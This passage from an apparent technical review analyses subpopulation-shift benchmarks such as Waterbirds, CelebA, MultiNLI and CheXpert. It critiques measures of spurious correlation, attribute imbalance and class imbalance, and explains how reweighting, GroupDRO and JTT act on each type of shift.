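| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.038 | 0.199 | −0.0631 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.012 | 0.172 | −0.0314 |
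| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.220 | 0.060 | 0.2866 |

The contributions add up to 0.373. The entropy is 0.542 for the class and 0.572 for the background, so the NMI is 2 × 0.373 / (0.542 + 0.572) = 0.67. Dividing the two entropies by log 2 gives normalized entropies of 0.78 and 0.82.

The same calculation for CelebA uses 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word. Negation words appear in 11,158 of 68,656 contradictions, 1,521 of 68,897 entailments and 1,992 of 68,622 neutral pairs. Idrissi et al. and Hill et al. report the same training counts for all three datasets, though Idrissi et al. swap the names in Waterbirds, which does not affect these measures.

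| Dataset | NMI | Normalized entropy of attribute | Normalized entropy of class | Groups missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | No |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | No |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.00 | No |

These values agree with those of Yang and colleagues, except for their class entropy of 0.99 for MultiNLI, whose three classes are almost exactly equal in size. Calculating the NMI of Waterbirds from their published components gives 0.46, because the paper lists mutual information in nats and entropies in bits.

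### How the types affect each other's scores

A measure of one type of shift can also depend on another type. CXRMultisite, a SubpopBench dataset for detecting pneumonia, combines X-rays from two hospitals so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. This creates a strong spurious correlation, but the normalized mutual information (NMI) between hospital and class is only 0.13. With equal classes, the same 90-to-10 pattern would score 0.53. The score is lower here because pneumonia patients make up less than 2% of the dataset, so there is little uncertainty about the class to begin with. A low NMI can therefore result from a weak correlation or a rare class.

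The attribute entropy of Waterbirds has a similar problem, because the imbalance in backgrounds is a by-product of the other two shifts. About 74% of the training images have land backgrounds, mainly because most of the birds are landbirds. If the classes were equal and the 95-to-5 pattern stayed the same, half the images would show land and the entropy would be 1.

However, the measures distinguish attribute imbalance from spurious correlation better than the formal definition of attribute imbalance, which also fits the standard example of spurious correlation. That example (group sizes 450/50/50/450) has an NMI of 0.53 and an attribute entropy of 1, while pure attribute imbalance (450/50/450/50) has an NMI of 0 and an attribute entropy of 0.47.

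The test for missing groups is the crudest measure because it only gives a yes or no answer. In NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass or water, Yang and colleagues removed every combination with fewer than 75 images from the training set. The test would give the same result whether this removed one group or a hundred. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, so their classification depends on how their makers built the test sets. Yang and colleagues assign each dataset to its dominant type, but the measures have no common scale, so deciding whether an NMI of 0.11 outweighs a class entropy of 0.61 takes judgement.

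### What the counts leave out

According to Bell and colleagues, how much harder a spurious correlation makes a task should depend on three things: how often the attribute and the class occur together, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the class. Mutual information measures only the first. A network given only greyscale images cannot use the link between colour and digit in Colored MNIST, however strong that link is. Replacing every background in Waterbirds with noise would remove the shortcut without changing the group counts.

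They also built Animals vs. Plants, a dataset of real photographs that shows the problem. It has exactly as many images in each group as Waterbirds, so its NMI is also 0.67. The attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A linear classifier on the features of a pretrained network could not identify the continent better than chance, though it did much better at telling animals from plants. A model is therefore unlikely to rely on the continent when classifying these images.

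Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they expect models to recognize most of the attributes in their datasets easily, since these are things like backgrounds and words. This is a reasonable response to the Animals vs. Plants case, but it is weaker for differences of degree like those in SpuCoMNIST, where changing only the size of the coloured patch had a large effect on ERM.

Other research makes the same distinction. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's *predictivity* (how well it indicates the class) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it), and finds that availability can matter more. In a simplified model of the data, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns a spurious feature before the core feature if the spurious feature is common and stronger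 than the core one. *UNMASK* (2026) treats the attributes that a text classifier exploits as a subset of those that correlate with the class in its training data. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that the two properties are related, since strengthening the correlation between a shortcut and the true label also made the shortcut more available.

### The statistic K

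To capture all three factors, Bell and colleagues train the same network twice. One copy, M_ERM, uses ERM. The other, M_RW, minimizes a weighted loss in which each example has the weight

w_i = N / N_{a_i, y_i}

where N is the size of the training set and the denominator is the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56 ≈ 86 and a landbird on land gets 1.4. The spurious correlation no longer lowers the weighted loss, so M_RW has less reason to use it. K compares the two models on the worst group (WG) of the test set:

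K = log [ P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_RW) / P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_ERM) ]

The numerator is the likelihood of the correct labels under the reweighted model, and the denominator is their likelihood under the ERM model. Bell and colleagues call the ratio a Bayes factor, although a Bayes factor normally averages over possible parameter values and this ratio compares two particular networks.

The log-likelihood in the formula could be a sum or an average over the group, but the published values, which range from −0.47 to 2.39, are easier to understand as averages. For example, if the ERM model gives waterbirds on land a 20% probability of being waterbirds and the reweighted model gives them 75%, then K is log(0.75/0.20) = 1.32, which is the published value for Waterbirds. K is near zero if reweighting makes little difference, and negative if it makes the model worse on this group.

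K is computed from probabilities, so it also reflects the model's confidence. In a two-class task, a model that assigns the correct class a probability of 40% and one that assigns it 0.1% make the same error, but the second adds six more units to K than the first.

### Checking K on altered datasets

Bell and colleagues tested K by changing one property of a dataset at a time.

| Change | Dataset | Effect on K |
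|---|---|---|
| Stronger correlation between attribute and class | Waterbirds, CelebA | Rises |
| More noise in the background | Waterbirds with a correlation | Falls |
| More noise in the background | Waterbirds without a correlation | No such fall |
| More noise on the bird | Waterbirds | Rises |
| More errors in the attribute labels | Waterbirds | Detects the correlation less well |

For the first test, they regenerated Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds and subsampled CelebA at a constant total size. They also tried a plain grey background, because networks can memorize noise, and it had the same effect as complete background noise. Even heavy noise on the bird left its outline visible, so the task never became impossible. Mutual information rose with the correlation, as it must, but did not change with noise in the background or on the bird.

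Two new datasets also gave the expected results. Citybirds, which replaces the land and water backgrounds of Waterbirds with rural and urban ones, has the same K as Waterbirds, 1.32. Animals vs. Plants has a K of 0.22.

Bell and colleagues also found that K was robust to changes in the training procedure. Replacing the reweighted model with one trained by GroupDRO gave values that correlated at 0.97 with the originals, and other learning rates and batch sizes gave correlations above 0.9. These checks are good evidence that K moves in the right direction when the shortcut becomes more or less useful within a dataset, but weaker evidence that K can be compared between datasets. The correlation would stay high even if every value doubled or the value for one dataset changed a lot.

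### Why Waterbirds and CelebA change places

Waterbirds has six times the NMI of CelebA (0.67 against 0.11), but CelebA has the higher K (2.39 against 1.32). The two measures can rank datasets differently because NMI averages over the whole training set, while K concerns only the worst group.

In CelebA, knowing a person's gender does not improve the best guess about whether they are blond. Since 75.8% of women and 98.0% of men are not blond, the best guess is "not blond" for both, and it is right 85.1% of the time overall. In Waterbirds, knowing the background raises the accuracy of the best guess about the type of bird from 76.8% to 95.0%.

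The two worst groups, however, are outnumbered by similar ratios. There are 48 non-blond men for every blond man, and 62 landbirds on land for every waterbird on land. The remaining difference between the two groups depends on how clearly the core features indicate the class.

A calculation for an ideal classifier shows how much this could matter. Let r be the ratio by which the wrong class outnumbers the right one among training examples with the same attribute value, and let L be the strength of the core evidence for the right class. ERM then gives the right class a probability of L/(L + r), and perfect reweighting gives it L/(L + 1), so

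K = log [ (L + r) / (L + 1) ]

If the core evidence is overwhelming, K is close to zero whatever the value of r. A K of 1.32 with r = 62 corresponds to evidence of about 21 to 1, while a K of 2.39 with r = 48 corresponds to only about 4 to 1. Real networks are not ideal, and the evidence varies from picture to picture, but weaker evidence in CelebA is plausible because blondness is a matter of degree.

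Class imbalance accounts for part of the difference. The ratio of 48 to 1 in CelebA is the product of a factor of 5.7 from class sizes and 8.4 from gender, while in Waterbirds the factors are 3.3 and 19. Reweighting by group corrects both. The SubpopBench results suggest that class sizes matter a great deal in CelebA. Drawing equally from the two classes, without using group labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA, but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds.

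### Testing K in turn

K measures how much group reweighting helps the worst group, whatever caused the problem. Bell and colleagues' description of it as the difficulty of a task *due to spurious correlation* is therefore too narrow. In CheXpert, the patients' race and gender carry almost no information about the diagnosis (NMI below 0.001), yet K is 1.35, slightly above that of Waterbirds. The likely reason is class imbalance. One class makes up about 90% of the data, and sampling the classes equally raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%. Replacing M_ERM with a model that balances only the classes would come closer to isolating the effect of the spurious correlation.

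K also depends on group labels, both to weight the training examples and to find the worst group. ImageNetBG lacks these labels, and SubpopBench treats its nine equally large classes as the groups instead. If K is computed with those groups, every example has the same weight and M_RW is just another ERM model. The published K of −0.01 would then not measure how much the network relies on backgrounds.

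Because K depends on the model, values for different kinds of network are not comparable. Bell and colleagues use ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and they acknowledge that the K of 1.00 for CivilComments cannot be compared with the values for image datasets. Even with one architecture, chance affects K. *Measured or Real?* (2026) shows that measurements derived from trained models change with the random seed, sometimes so much that their estimated reliability is near zero. The list of K values has no standard errors. In SubpopBench, the worst-group accuracy of ERM on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three seeds. The worst group in the CelebA test set is blond men, with only 180 examples.

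The most serious assumption is that reweighting is the right correction. MultiNLI has a K of −0.15, which suggests that its spurious correlation does no harm. But in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 67.6% to 78.0%, while group reweighting reached only 69.6%. Computing K with GroupDRO instead of reweighting might therefore change the result for MultiNLI, even though the two versions of K agree closely over all the datasets together.

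Reweighting is also sensitive to when training stops. In a simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, 1,200 noise features let a model memorize its training examples. Reweighting worked at first, but worst-group accuracy fell as training continued. Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy collapse during training on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI when they gave rare groups more weight in the loss. K is computed from models trained until their validation loss stops improving, so a low value may mean that M_RW had already begun to deteriorate.

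Some groups in NICO++ have no training examples, so reweighting cannot make up for their absence. NICO++ also has the lowest K of all, −0.47, but if its worst group is one of those missing from training, we cannot tell from K whether the network relied on the context.

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, take account of the core features without comparing two classifiers. They measure the information about the class that the spurious features B contain and the core features F do not:

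Uni(Y : B | F) = min over Q of I_Q(Y ; B | F)

The minimum is over all joint distributions Q that preserve the class's observed relationships with B and with F. The result cannot exceed I(Y;B), and adding core features can only lower it. On Waterbirds, the background had more unique information about the class than the bird did. Reweighting the data greatly reduced the background's unique information, and worst-group accuracy rose as it fell.

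This measure also depends on a model. In a correctly labelled Waterbirds dataset, the bird's species determines the class, so a perfect description of the bird would leave the background with no unique information. Halder and colleagues obtain a positive value because they first compress the images into a small number of clusters with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. How spurious the background appears therefore depends on how much information about the bird the compression preserves.

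## What each popular dataset tests

Yang and colleagues mark each SubpopBench dataset with the types of shift it contains. In the table, SC stands for spurious correlation, AI for attribute imbalance, CI for class imbalance and AG for attribute generalization. Group sizes are for the training set.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Smallest group | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 56 (1.2%) | SC, AI, CI |
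| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | 1,387 (0.9%) | SC, CI |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 196 (8.6%) | SC |
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia or no pneumonia | Hospital | 574 (0.2%) | SC, AI, CI |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 1,521 (0.7%) | AI |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not toxic | Eight demographic identities | 1,003 (0.7%) | AI, CI |
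| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray with or without a finding | Race and gender (six values) | 7,846 (2.6%) | AI |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray with or without a finding | Race and gender (six values) | 506 (0.3%) | AI, CI |
| MIMICNotes | Death or survival, from hospital notes | Gender | 676 (4.2%) | CI |
| ImageNetBG | Nine kinds of object | None recorded | Unknown | AG |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | Six contexts | 0 | AI, CI, AG |
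| Living17 | 17 kinds of animal | None | Unknown | AG |

The marks for mild shifts are a matter of judgement and do not follow a strict cut-off. A lower normalized class entropy means more imbalance, yet NICO++ counts as class-imbalanced at 0.98, while MIMIC-CXR, at 0.97, does not.

The types also describe the training sets more than any change between training and test. Jo and colleagues list the CelebA test counts, which show that blond people make up 14.9% of the training set and 13.3% of the test set, and that blond men make up about 0.9% of both. The blond class is therefore slightly smaller in the test set, although Rudner and colleagues, who use CelebA as their example of a class shift, state that it is larger. The MultiNLI test set also has the same group proportions as the training set, according to *AGRO* (2022), and Yang and colleagues split the chest X-rays at random. In these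 datasets the shift comes from the metric, since worst-group accuracy counts only the group with the lowest accuracy. In Waterbirds, NICO++, ImageNetBG and Living17, the test set does differ in composition from the training set.

### Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CXRMultisite

Waterbirds has by far the strongest measured correlation between attribute and class in SubpopBench. Its normalized mutual information (NMI) is 0.67, and the next highest is 0.13.

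Waterbirds mislabels three landbird species (the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark) as waterbirds, so a model loses accuracy when it correctly classifies a meadowlark as a landbird. Correcting the labels raised GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy by 3.5 points. On the original labels, only 1.6 points separated the five methods that use group labels in the comparison by Jo and colleagues, so the label errors have a larger effect than the differences researchers use to rank these methods.

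*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes CelebA as a way to study attribute imbalance, but SubpopBench does not mark the dataset for that type of shift. Neither gender is rare in the dataset overall, since women make up 58% of the training images and men 42%, which gives a normalized entropy of 0.98. Men are rare only among blond people, where they make up 5.7%, compared with 48% among people who are not blond.

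"Spurious correlation with class imbalance" is a more informative description than "attribute imbalance" because the ratio of women to men differs between the two classes, which is the mark of a spurious correlation. To and colleagues could argue that the data meet the formal condition for attribute imbalance, since women greatly outnumber men in the blond class, but they also explain that models overfit to the link between blond hair and women.

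Bell and colleagues object to CelebA for another reason, and recommend that nobody use it for benchmarking. They argue that tying hair colour to the dataset's gender attribute, which records whether annotators perceived a person as a man or a woman, reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

MetaShift is the only dataset with a spurious correlation and no other type of shift. Cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors, but the two animals are almost equally common overall, as are the two settings. The correlation is mild (NMI 0.13), and the smallest group has 196 of the 2,276 training images. ERM reaches 82.1% accuracy on the worst group, which leaves much less room for improvement than the 69.1% on Waterbirds. All four combinations of animal and setting occur in the SubpopBench training data, so this version cannot test unseen combinations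 of objects and contexts, the use for which To and colleagues recommend MetaShift.

CXRMultisite combines chest X-rays from two hospitals, the sources of MIMIC-CXR (Boston) and CheXpert (Stanford). Of the three types of shift marked for it, attribute imbalance is a by-product of the other two. Nearly all the patients are healthy and most of the healthy patients come from one hospital, so patients from the other hospital are necessarily rare.

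The published description of CXRMultisite seems to swap the two hospitals. It lists CheXpert as the source of 90% of the healthy patients, but the largest training group has 299,089 images and all of CheXpert has only about 223,000, so most of the healthy patients must come from MIMIC-CXR. The error does not affect the type of shift, but it would matter to anyone studying which features of the scans a model uses.

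### Is negation in MultiNLI rare or misleading?

MultiNLI is the most disputed dataset. Its attribute records whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". These words appear in 14,671 of the 206,175 training examples, or 7.1%. Of these examples, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the examples without a negation word.

SubpopBench marks only attribute imbalance for MultiNLI. The measures support this choice, since the attribute has the lowest normalized entropy in the suite (0.37) and an NMI with the class of just 0.04. The NMI is low because few examples contain a negation word. A rule that answers "contradiction" when it finds a negation word and "entailment" otherwise would be right for 38.1% of the training set, while always answering "entailment" would be right for 33.4%. This gain of less than five points compares with a gain of 18 points from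 using the background in Waterbirds.

MultiNLI looks much closer to the accepted cases of spurious correlation when measured by Cramér's V, which Yang and colleagues also report. Cramér's V is a measure of association based on the chi-squared statistic and runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.25 for MultiNLI and 0.31 for CelebA, whereas the NMI of CelebA is almost three times that of MultiNLI. Putting the two datasets in different categories would be hard to justify by Cramér's V.

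The errors also seem to come from the correlation between negation and contradiction. If the 14,671 examples with negation words were spread evenly over the three classes, each class would have about 4,890 of them. Negation would be just as rare but would no longer predict contradiction, so an ideal classifier would have no reason to treat these examples differently. In the real dataset, contradictions with a negation word outnumber entailments with one by more than seven to one. Rarity alone also does not predict which group does worst. The smallest group is entailment with negation, but according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation, a group about 30% larger. Neutral pairs may be harder to recognize.

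Ghaznavi and colleagues support the SubpopBench label with experiments. Their method finds groups without annotations by using a trained model's predictions to split each class of the validation data into two sets. If the model relies on a spurious attribute, the rare group should be much more common in one set than in the other. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on datasets with spurious correlations, but was only 1.1 and 1.9 points for two MultiNLI classes and 0.8 points for the rarer class in CivilComments. They conclude that the attributes in these two datasets do not predict the class label well enough to show clearly in the model's output, and they treat both datasets as outside the method's scope.

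This comparison is less informative than it looks because the largest possible difference depends on how common the rare group is. In the Waterbirds validation set, half of each class has the unusual background, so the difference could be as large as 100 points. In MultiNLI, negation words occur in only 2.2% of entailments and 2.9% of neutral pairs. If the two sets are equally large, the difference cannot exceed 4.4 points for entailments and 5.8 for neutral pairs, even if every example with negation ends up in the same set. The observed differences of 1.1 and 1.9 points are not negligible relative to those limits. The experiment does show that this method has only a small difference to exploit on MultiNLI.

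Later papers do not agree on what to call the shift in MultiNLI. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes negation as strongly correlated with contradiction. To and colleagues call the link a spurious association when they describe the dataset, but cite MultiNLI as an example of attribute imbalance when they discuss their results. Rudner and colleagues also use both descriptions in one paper. The two descriptions are compatible, since MultiNLI has an attribute that is both rare and misleading. But SubpopBench uses MultiNLI as an example of attribute imbalance alone, and it is poor evidence for that.

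The choice of attribute also affects what the dataset tests. The four-word list leaves out "not", so "The museum is not open" counts as a sentence without negation. *AGRO* tests a second shortcut in the same data, the correlation between entailment and the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. A model that relied on it would judge that "the dog chased the cat" entails "the cat chased the dog". The standard six groups do not separate examples by word overlap, so a model could score well on all of them and still make this mistake.

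### CivilComments and the hospital datasets

The number of groups in CivilComments varies between papers. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues follow WILDS and test on 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two classes. *AGRO* describes training with groups that record only whether a comment mentions Black people, then testing on all 16. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses a coarse version with four groups, which records only whether a comment mentions any of the identities.

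*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* calls the coarse attribute a spurious correlation because identities come up more often in toxic comments. In the training counts from *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023), 16.4% of the 108,121 comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the 160,917 that do not. The rate is about twice as high, but most comments that mention an identity are still harmless. These counts give an NMI of 0.02, the same value that Yang and colleagues report for their version with eight identities.

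The coarse attribute is close to balanced, with a 40-to-60 split and a normalized entropy of 0.97, so merging the identities removes most of the attribute imbalance that SubpopBench reports. Class imbalance remains in both versions. The type of shift depends on both the dataset and the chosen attribute, so the name "CivilComments" alone doesn't identify which shift a paper tested.

MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are useful to compare because Yang and colleagues prepared them in the same way, with the same task and attribute. Race and gender are unevenly distributed to a similar extent, with normalized entropies of 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.85 in CheXpert. The main difference is the class balance, which is about 60 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR and 90 to 10 in CheXpert. ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 68.6% on MIMIC-CXR and 41.7% on CheXpert. This suggests that CheXpert's difficulty comes more from its class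 imbalance than from its demographic groups, although the hospitals, patients and labelling may also differ.

To and colleagues describe CheXpert as class-imbalanced because some medical conditions are rare, but elsewhere in the same paper they list it as an example of attribute imbalance. SubpopBench merges all the conditions into one label, so its class imbalance is between X-rays with a finding and X-rays without one.

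The smallest group in MIMIC-CXR is small only relative to the dataset's other groups. It has 7,846 training images, more than the entire Waterbirds training set. If examples from other groups help at all, a network should have enough data to learn from, so the dataset is an easy test of attribute imbalance.

MIMICNotes is the clearest case of class imbalance. The model uses notes from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital to predict whether the patient will die. Yang and colleagues represent these notes by weighted frequencies of 5,000 words. About 9.5% of the patients die. Men and women are almost equally common, and gender is almost uninformative about mortality (NMI below 0.0001). The smallest group's share of the data is about equal to the share of the rarer gender times the share of deaths. ERM already reaches 80.4% on the worst group.

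### Three datasets, three kinds of novelty

NICO++, ImageNetBG and Living17 share the label of attribute generalization, but the novelty in their test sets differs.

The training set of **NICO++** includes every class and every context, but not the rarest pairs of them. In principle, a model could learn what the class in a missing pair looks like from other contexts, and what the context looks like from other classes.

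The worst-group scores on NICO++ are also very coarse. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test images for each pair, which would make 18,000 for 360 pairs, but the test set has 17,483, so some pairs have fewer. Two of the methods in their main results score exactly 33.3% on the worst group, and one scores exactly 25.0%, with no variation over three runs. Neither score is possible with 50 images, where accuracy moves in steps of two points, so the worst groups must be smaller, perhaps with only a few images. To and colleagues report that their method raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to 50.0%, which in a group of six images would be one more correct answer.

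**ImageNetBG** tests whether models can still recognize objects when the backgrounds change. Models train on ordinary photographs of nine kinds of object and are tested on pictures whose backgrounds come from other, randomly chosen photographs. Yang and colleagues classify this as attribute generalization because models do not see the test backgrounds in training. However, a dog on a background from a picture of a fish is more a new combination of object and background than a new kind of background. Bell and colleagues note that the dataset's creators intended backgrounds to correlate with classes, so the training set probably also contains a spurious correlation. The SubpopBench version has no background labels, so nobody can use it to calculate the strength of that correlation.

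**Living17** tests a model on subclasses that are missing from its training set, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of an attribute is hard to apply to it. The subclasses are all ImageNet classes, which the standard pretrained ResNet-50 has already learned from labelled examples. With those weights, the dataset no longer tests whether a model can handle animals it has never seen. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training from scratch, and ERM scores 27.7%. To and colleagues, who use a pretrained ResNet-50 for their image datasets, report 48.0% for ERM. Pretraining probably explains much of this 20-point difference.

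### Two tests for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose two basic tests for a benchmark of spurious correlations. The first, *ERM failure*, checks whether an ordinarily trained model does worse on some groups than on others, measured by the standard deviation of its accuracy across the groups. The second, *discriminative power*, checks whether different methods get different scores, measured by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across 22 methods. The table gives the results in percentage points for seven SubpopBench datasets and for Animals vs. Plants, their own dataset, which has a correlation that networks can hardly use.

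| Dataset | ERM failure | Discriminative power |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 |
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 |

ImageNetBG fails both tests, but the first test cannot detect the problem that ImageNetBG was made to reveal. Its groups are the nine classes, and every test picture has a swapped background. If swapping backgrounds lowered a model's accuracy by 30 points in every class, accuracy would still be the same across the groups, and the dataset would fail the first test. Measuring this drop would require comparing accuracy on the same objects with their original backgrounds and with new ones.

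The missing labels also weaken the second test, because reweighting does nothing when the groups are equally large. Methods that weight classes by size then become the same procedure as ERM, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between them. In the results of Yang and colleagues, three such methods score exactly the same as ERM on ImageNetBG, 76.8% with a standard deviation of 0.9, and they also match ERM exactly on Living17.

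The fault therefore lies mainly in how SubpopBench uses ImageNetBG, and in testing for differences between groups in a dataset without usable groups. Bell and colleagues make a similar point about MultiNLI, which fails a third test of theirs. They criticize its use for a purpose it was not built for. They also acknowledge that both of their tests depend on well-defined group attributes, and that a dataset can fail a test as implemented without lacking the property the test is meant to measure. They are still right that ranking methods on this version of ImageNetBG shows little about how the methods handle spurious correlations.

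Passing the tests doesn't prove that a dataset has a spurious correlation either. CheXpert has the highest values in the table, although its difficulty seems to come mainly from class imbalance. Animals vs. Plants passes both tests, even though its makers designed it without a usable shortcut. Bell and colleagues set no numerical threshold, and the gap in discriminative power between MetaShift, which passes, and ImageNetBG, which fails, is only 0.79 points.

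A high standard deviation can also come from a few methods that do badly, as Bell and colleagues concede when they mention outliers. A dataset where this happens can expose harmful methods without showing which ones help. On MultiNLI in the setting without group labels, for example, no method in the main results of Yang and colleagues beats ERM by more than 0.4 points, but one falls 18 points behind.

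### What averages by dominant type combine

Six of the 12 datasets are marked for only one type of shift. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels to confirm this, and the mark for MultiNLI is disputed. The other three each isolate one type of shift reasonably well: MetaShift (spurious correlation), MIMIC-CXR (attribute imbalance) and MIMICNotes (class imbalance).

Yang and colleagues nevertheless assign every dataset to its dominant type and average the results within each type. They report that rebalancing the final layer of a network raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points under spurious correlation, 11.9 under class imbalance, and 0.0 under attribute imbalance. These averages depend heavily on which datasets they assign to each type.

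Classifier re-training (CRT), a method in the suite, keeps the features learned by ERM and retrains the final layer on class-balanced data. Without group labels, it gained 12.0 points on CelebA, 11.7 on CXRMultisite and 7.2 on Waterbirds, all of which have unequal classes as well as a spurious correlation. It gained only 1.0 on MetaShift, where the classes are balanced. Much of the 8.0-point average gain across the four datasets may therefore come from correcting class imbalance, but the comparison does not prove this because MetaShift also has less room for improvement.

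CheXpert affects the averages even more. CRT gained 32.9 points on it, so it cannot be among the datasets behind the average of 0.0 for attribute imbalance, even though SubpopBench marks it for that type too. It almost certainly counts towards class imbalance. If it counted towards attribute imbalance with MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, CRT's average gain on the three would be 10.5 points, and attribute imbalance would look like the type of shift that rebalancing handles best.

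On the three clean datasets alone, CRT changed worst-group accuracy by +1.0 points for spurious correlation, −0.5 for attribute imbalance and +3.0 for class imbalance. The order is the same as in the published averages, but the differences are much smaller, and each figure comes from a single dataset with a mild shift.

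## How the methods act on each type of shift

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, skewed training proportions bias even an ideal classifier because they enter the odds formula through the attribute ratio and the class ratio. Most SubpopBench methods in effect remove one or both ratios. Some change how much each training example counts, some alter the examples or the features, and some refit only the network's last layer.

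### Balancing by class or by group

A method can discard common examples, sample rare ones more often, or multiply the loss on the rare class by the ratio of the class sizes. Hill and colleagues note that this last approach has the same effect on average as changing the sampling.

Balancing the classes evens out only the class ratio, while balancing the groups evens out both ratios. The table shows the weighted ratio of landbirds to waterbirds on each background of the Waterbirds training set.

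| Correction | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 to 1 | 1 to 5.7 |
| Equal classes | 19 to 1 | 1 to 19 |
| Equal groups | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Mismatched images counted 19 times | 3.3 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

Equal classes reduce the bias against waterbirds on land, but they increase the bias against landbirds on water.

*Balanced softmax* removes the class ratio inside the model's output. A classifier normally turns its scores z_1, …, z_K for the K classes into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k). During training, balanced softmax first adds the logarithm of π_y, the share of class y in the training set:

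P_train(y|x) = exp(z_y + log π_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k + log π_k)

At test time, the model uses the scores without the log π terms. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given x in the training data is proportional to π_y · P(x|y). The added term accounts for π_y, so z_y only has to represent log P(x|y), up to a constant that all classes share. If the bird's core features favour "waterbird" by 4 to 1 and landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 9 to 1 in the training set, the training odds of "waterbird" are 4/9. Removing the log π terms adds log 9 to the log odds, so the difference between the two scores is log(4/9) + log 9 = log 4, which gives "waterbird" the correct probability of 80%.

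In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CheXpert, where class imbalance is the main problem, balanced softmax raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 73.8%. Reweighting the classes raised it to 73.7%.

Under pure attribute imbalance, both ratios equal 1, so there is no bias to correct. Group weights would still make rare examples count for more while the network learns its features, which could help if the class looks different in those examples.

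### Weights that follow the errors

GroupDRO sets its weights by the loss of each group instead of its size. It keeps a weight q_g for every group g and updates the weights at each training step:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η L_h)

Here L_g is the current loss on group g, and η controls how fast the group weights change. Training then updates the network to reduce Σ_g q_g L_g. With η = 0.01, the default in SubpopBench, if one group has a steady loss of 2.0 and another has a steady loss of 0.1, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by a factor of exp(0.019), about 1.02, per step, and by a factor of 6.7 over 100 steps.

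GroupDRO can give more weight to a group that is common but difficult, which fixed weights based on group size cannot do. However, a large network can eventually fit every training example. The group losses then all approach zero, and the weights stop changing. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* found early stopping crucial for GroupDRO on many datasets.

Without group labels, GroupDRO treats each class as a group, so it cannot target the attribute ratio. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 68.3% without group labels and 89.0% with them in training and validation, according to the SubpopBench figures quoted in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Better model selection explains only part of the difference, since ERM, which doesn't use group labels in training, rises from 57.6% to 62.6%.

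Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for its training data because it gives extra weight to the examples its first model misclassified. If that model classified Waterbirds purely by background, it would misclassify exactly the 240 mismatched images. Counting each of these 19 times would give 3,498 landbirds and 1,064 waterbirds on land, and 3,496 and 1,057 on water. Both ratios are 3.3 to 1, the original class ratio, as in the last row of the table. In this ideal case, JTT removes the attribute ratio and keeps the class ratio, which is the opposite of what balancing the classes does.

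Real models also make mistakes for other reasons, such as ambiguous images and wrong labels. This may be why JTT had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM (64.9% compared with 68.6%) on MIMIC-CXR, where race and gender reveal little about the class. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) makes the weight of a misclassified example depend on the first model's uncertainty about it.

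### Blended examples and invariance penalties

*Mixup* trains on blends of two random examples, with input λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j and label λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j for a random λ between 0 and 1. It does not target either ratio.
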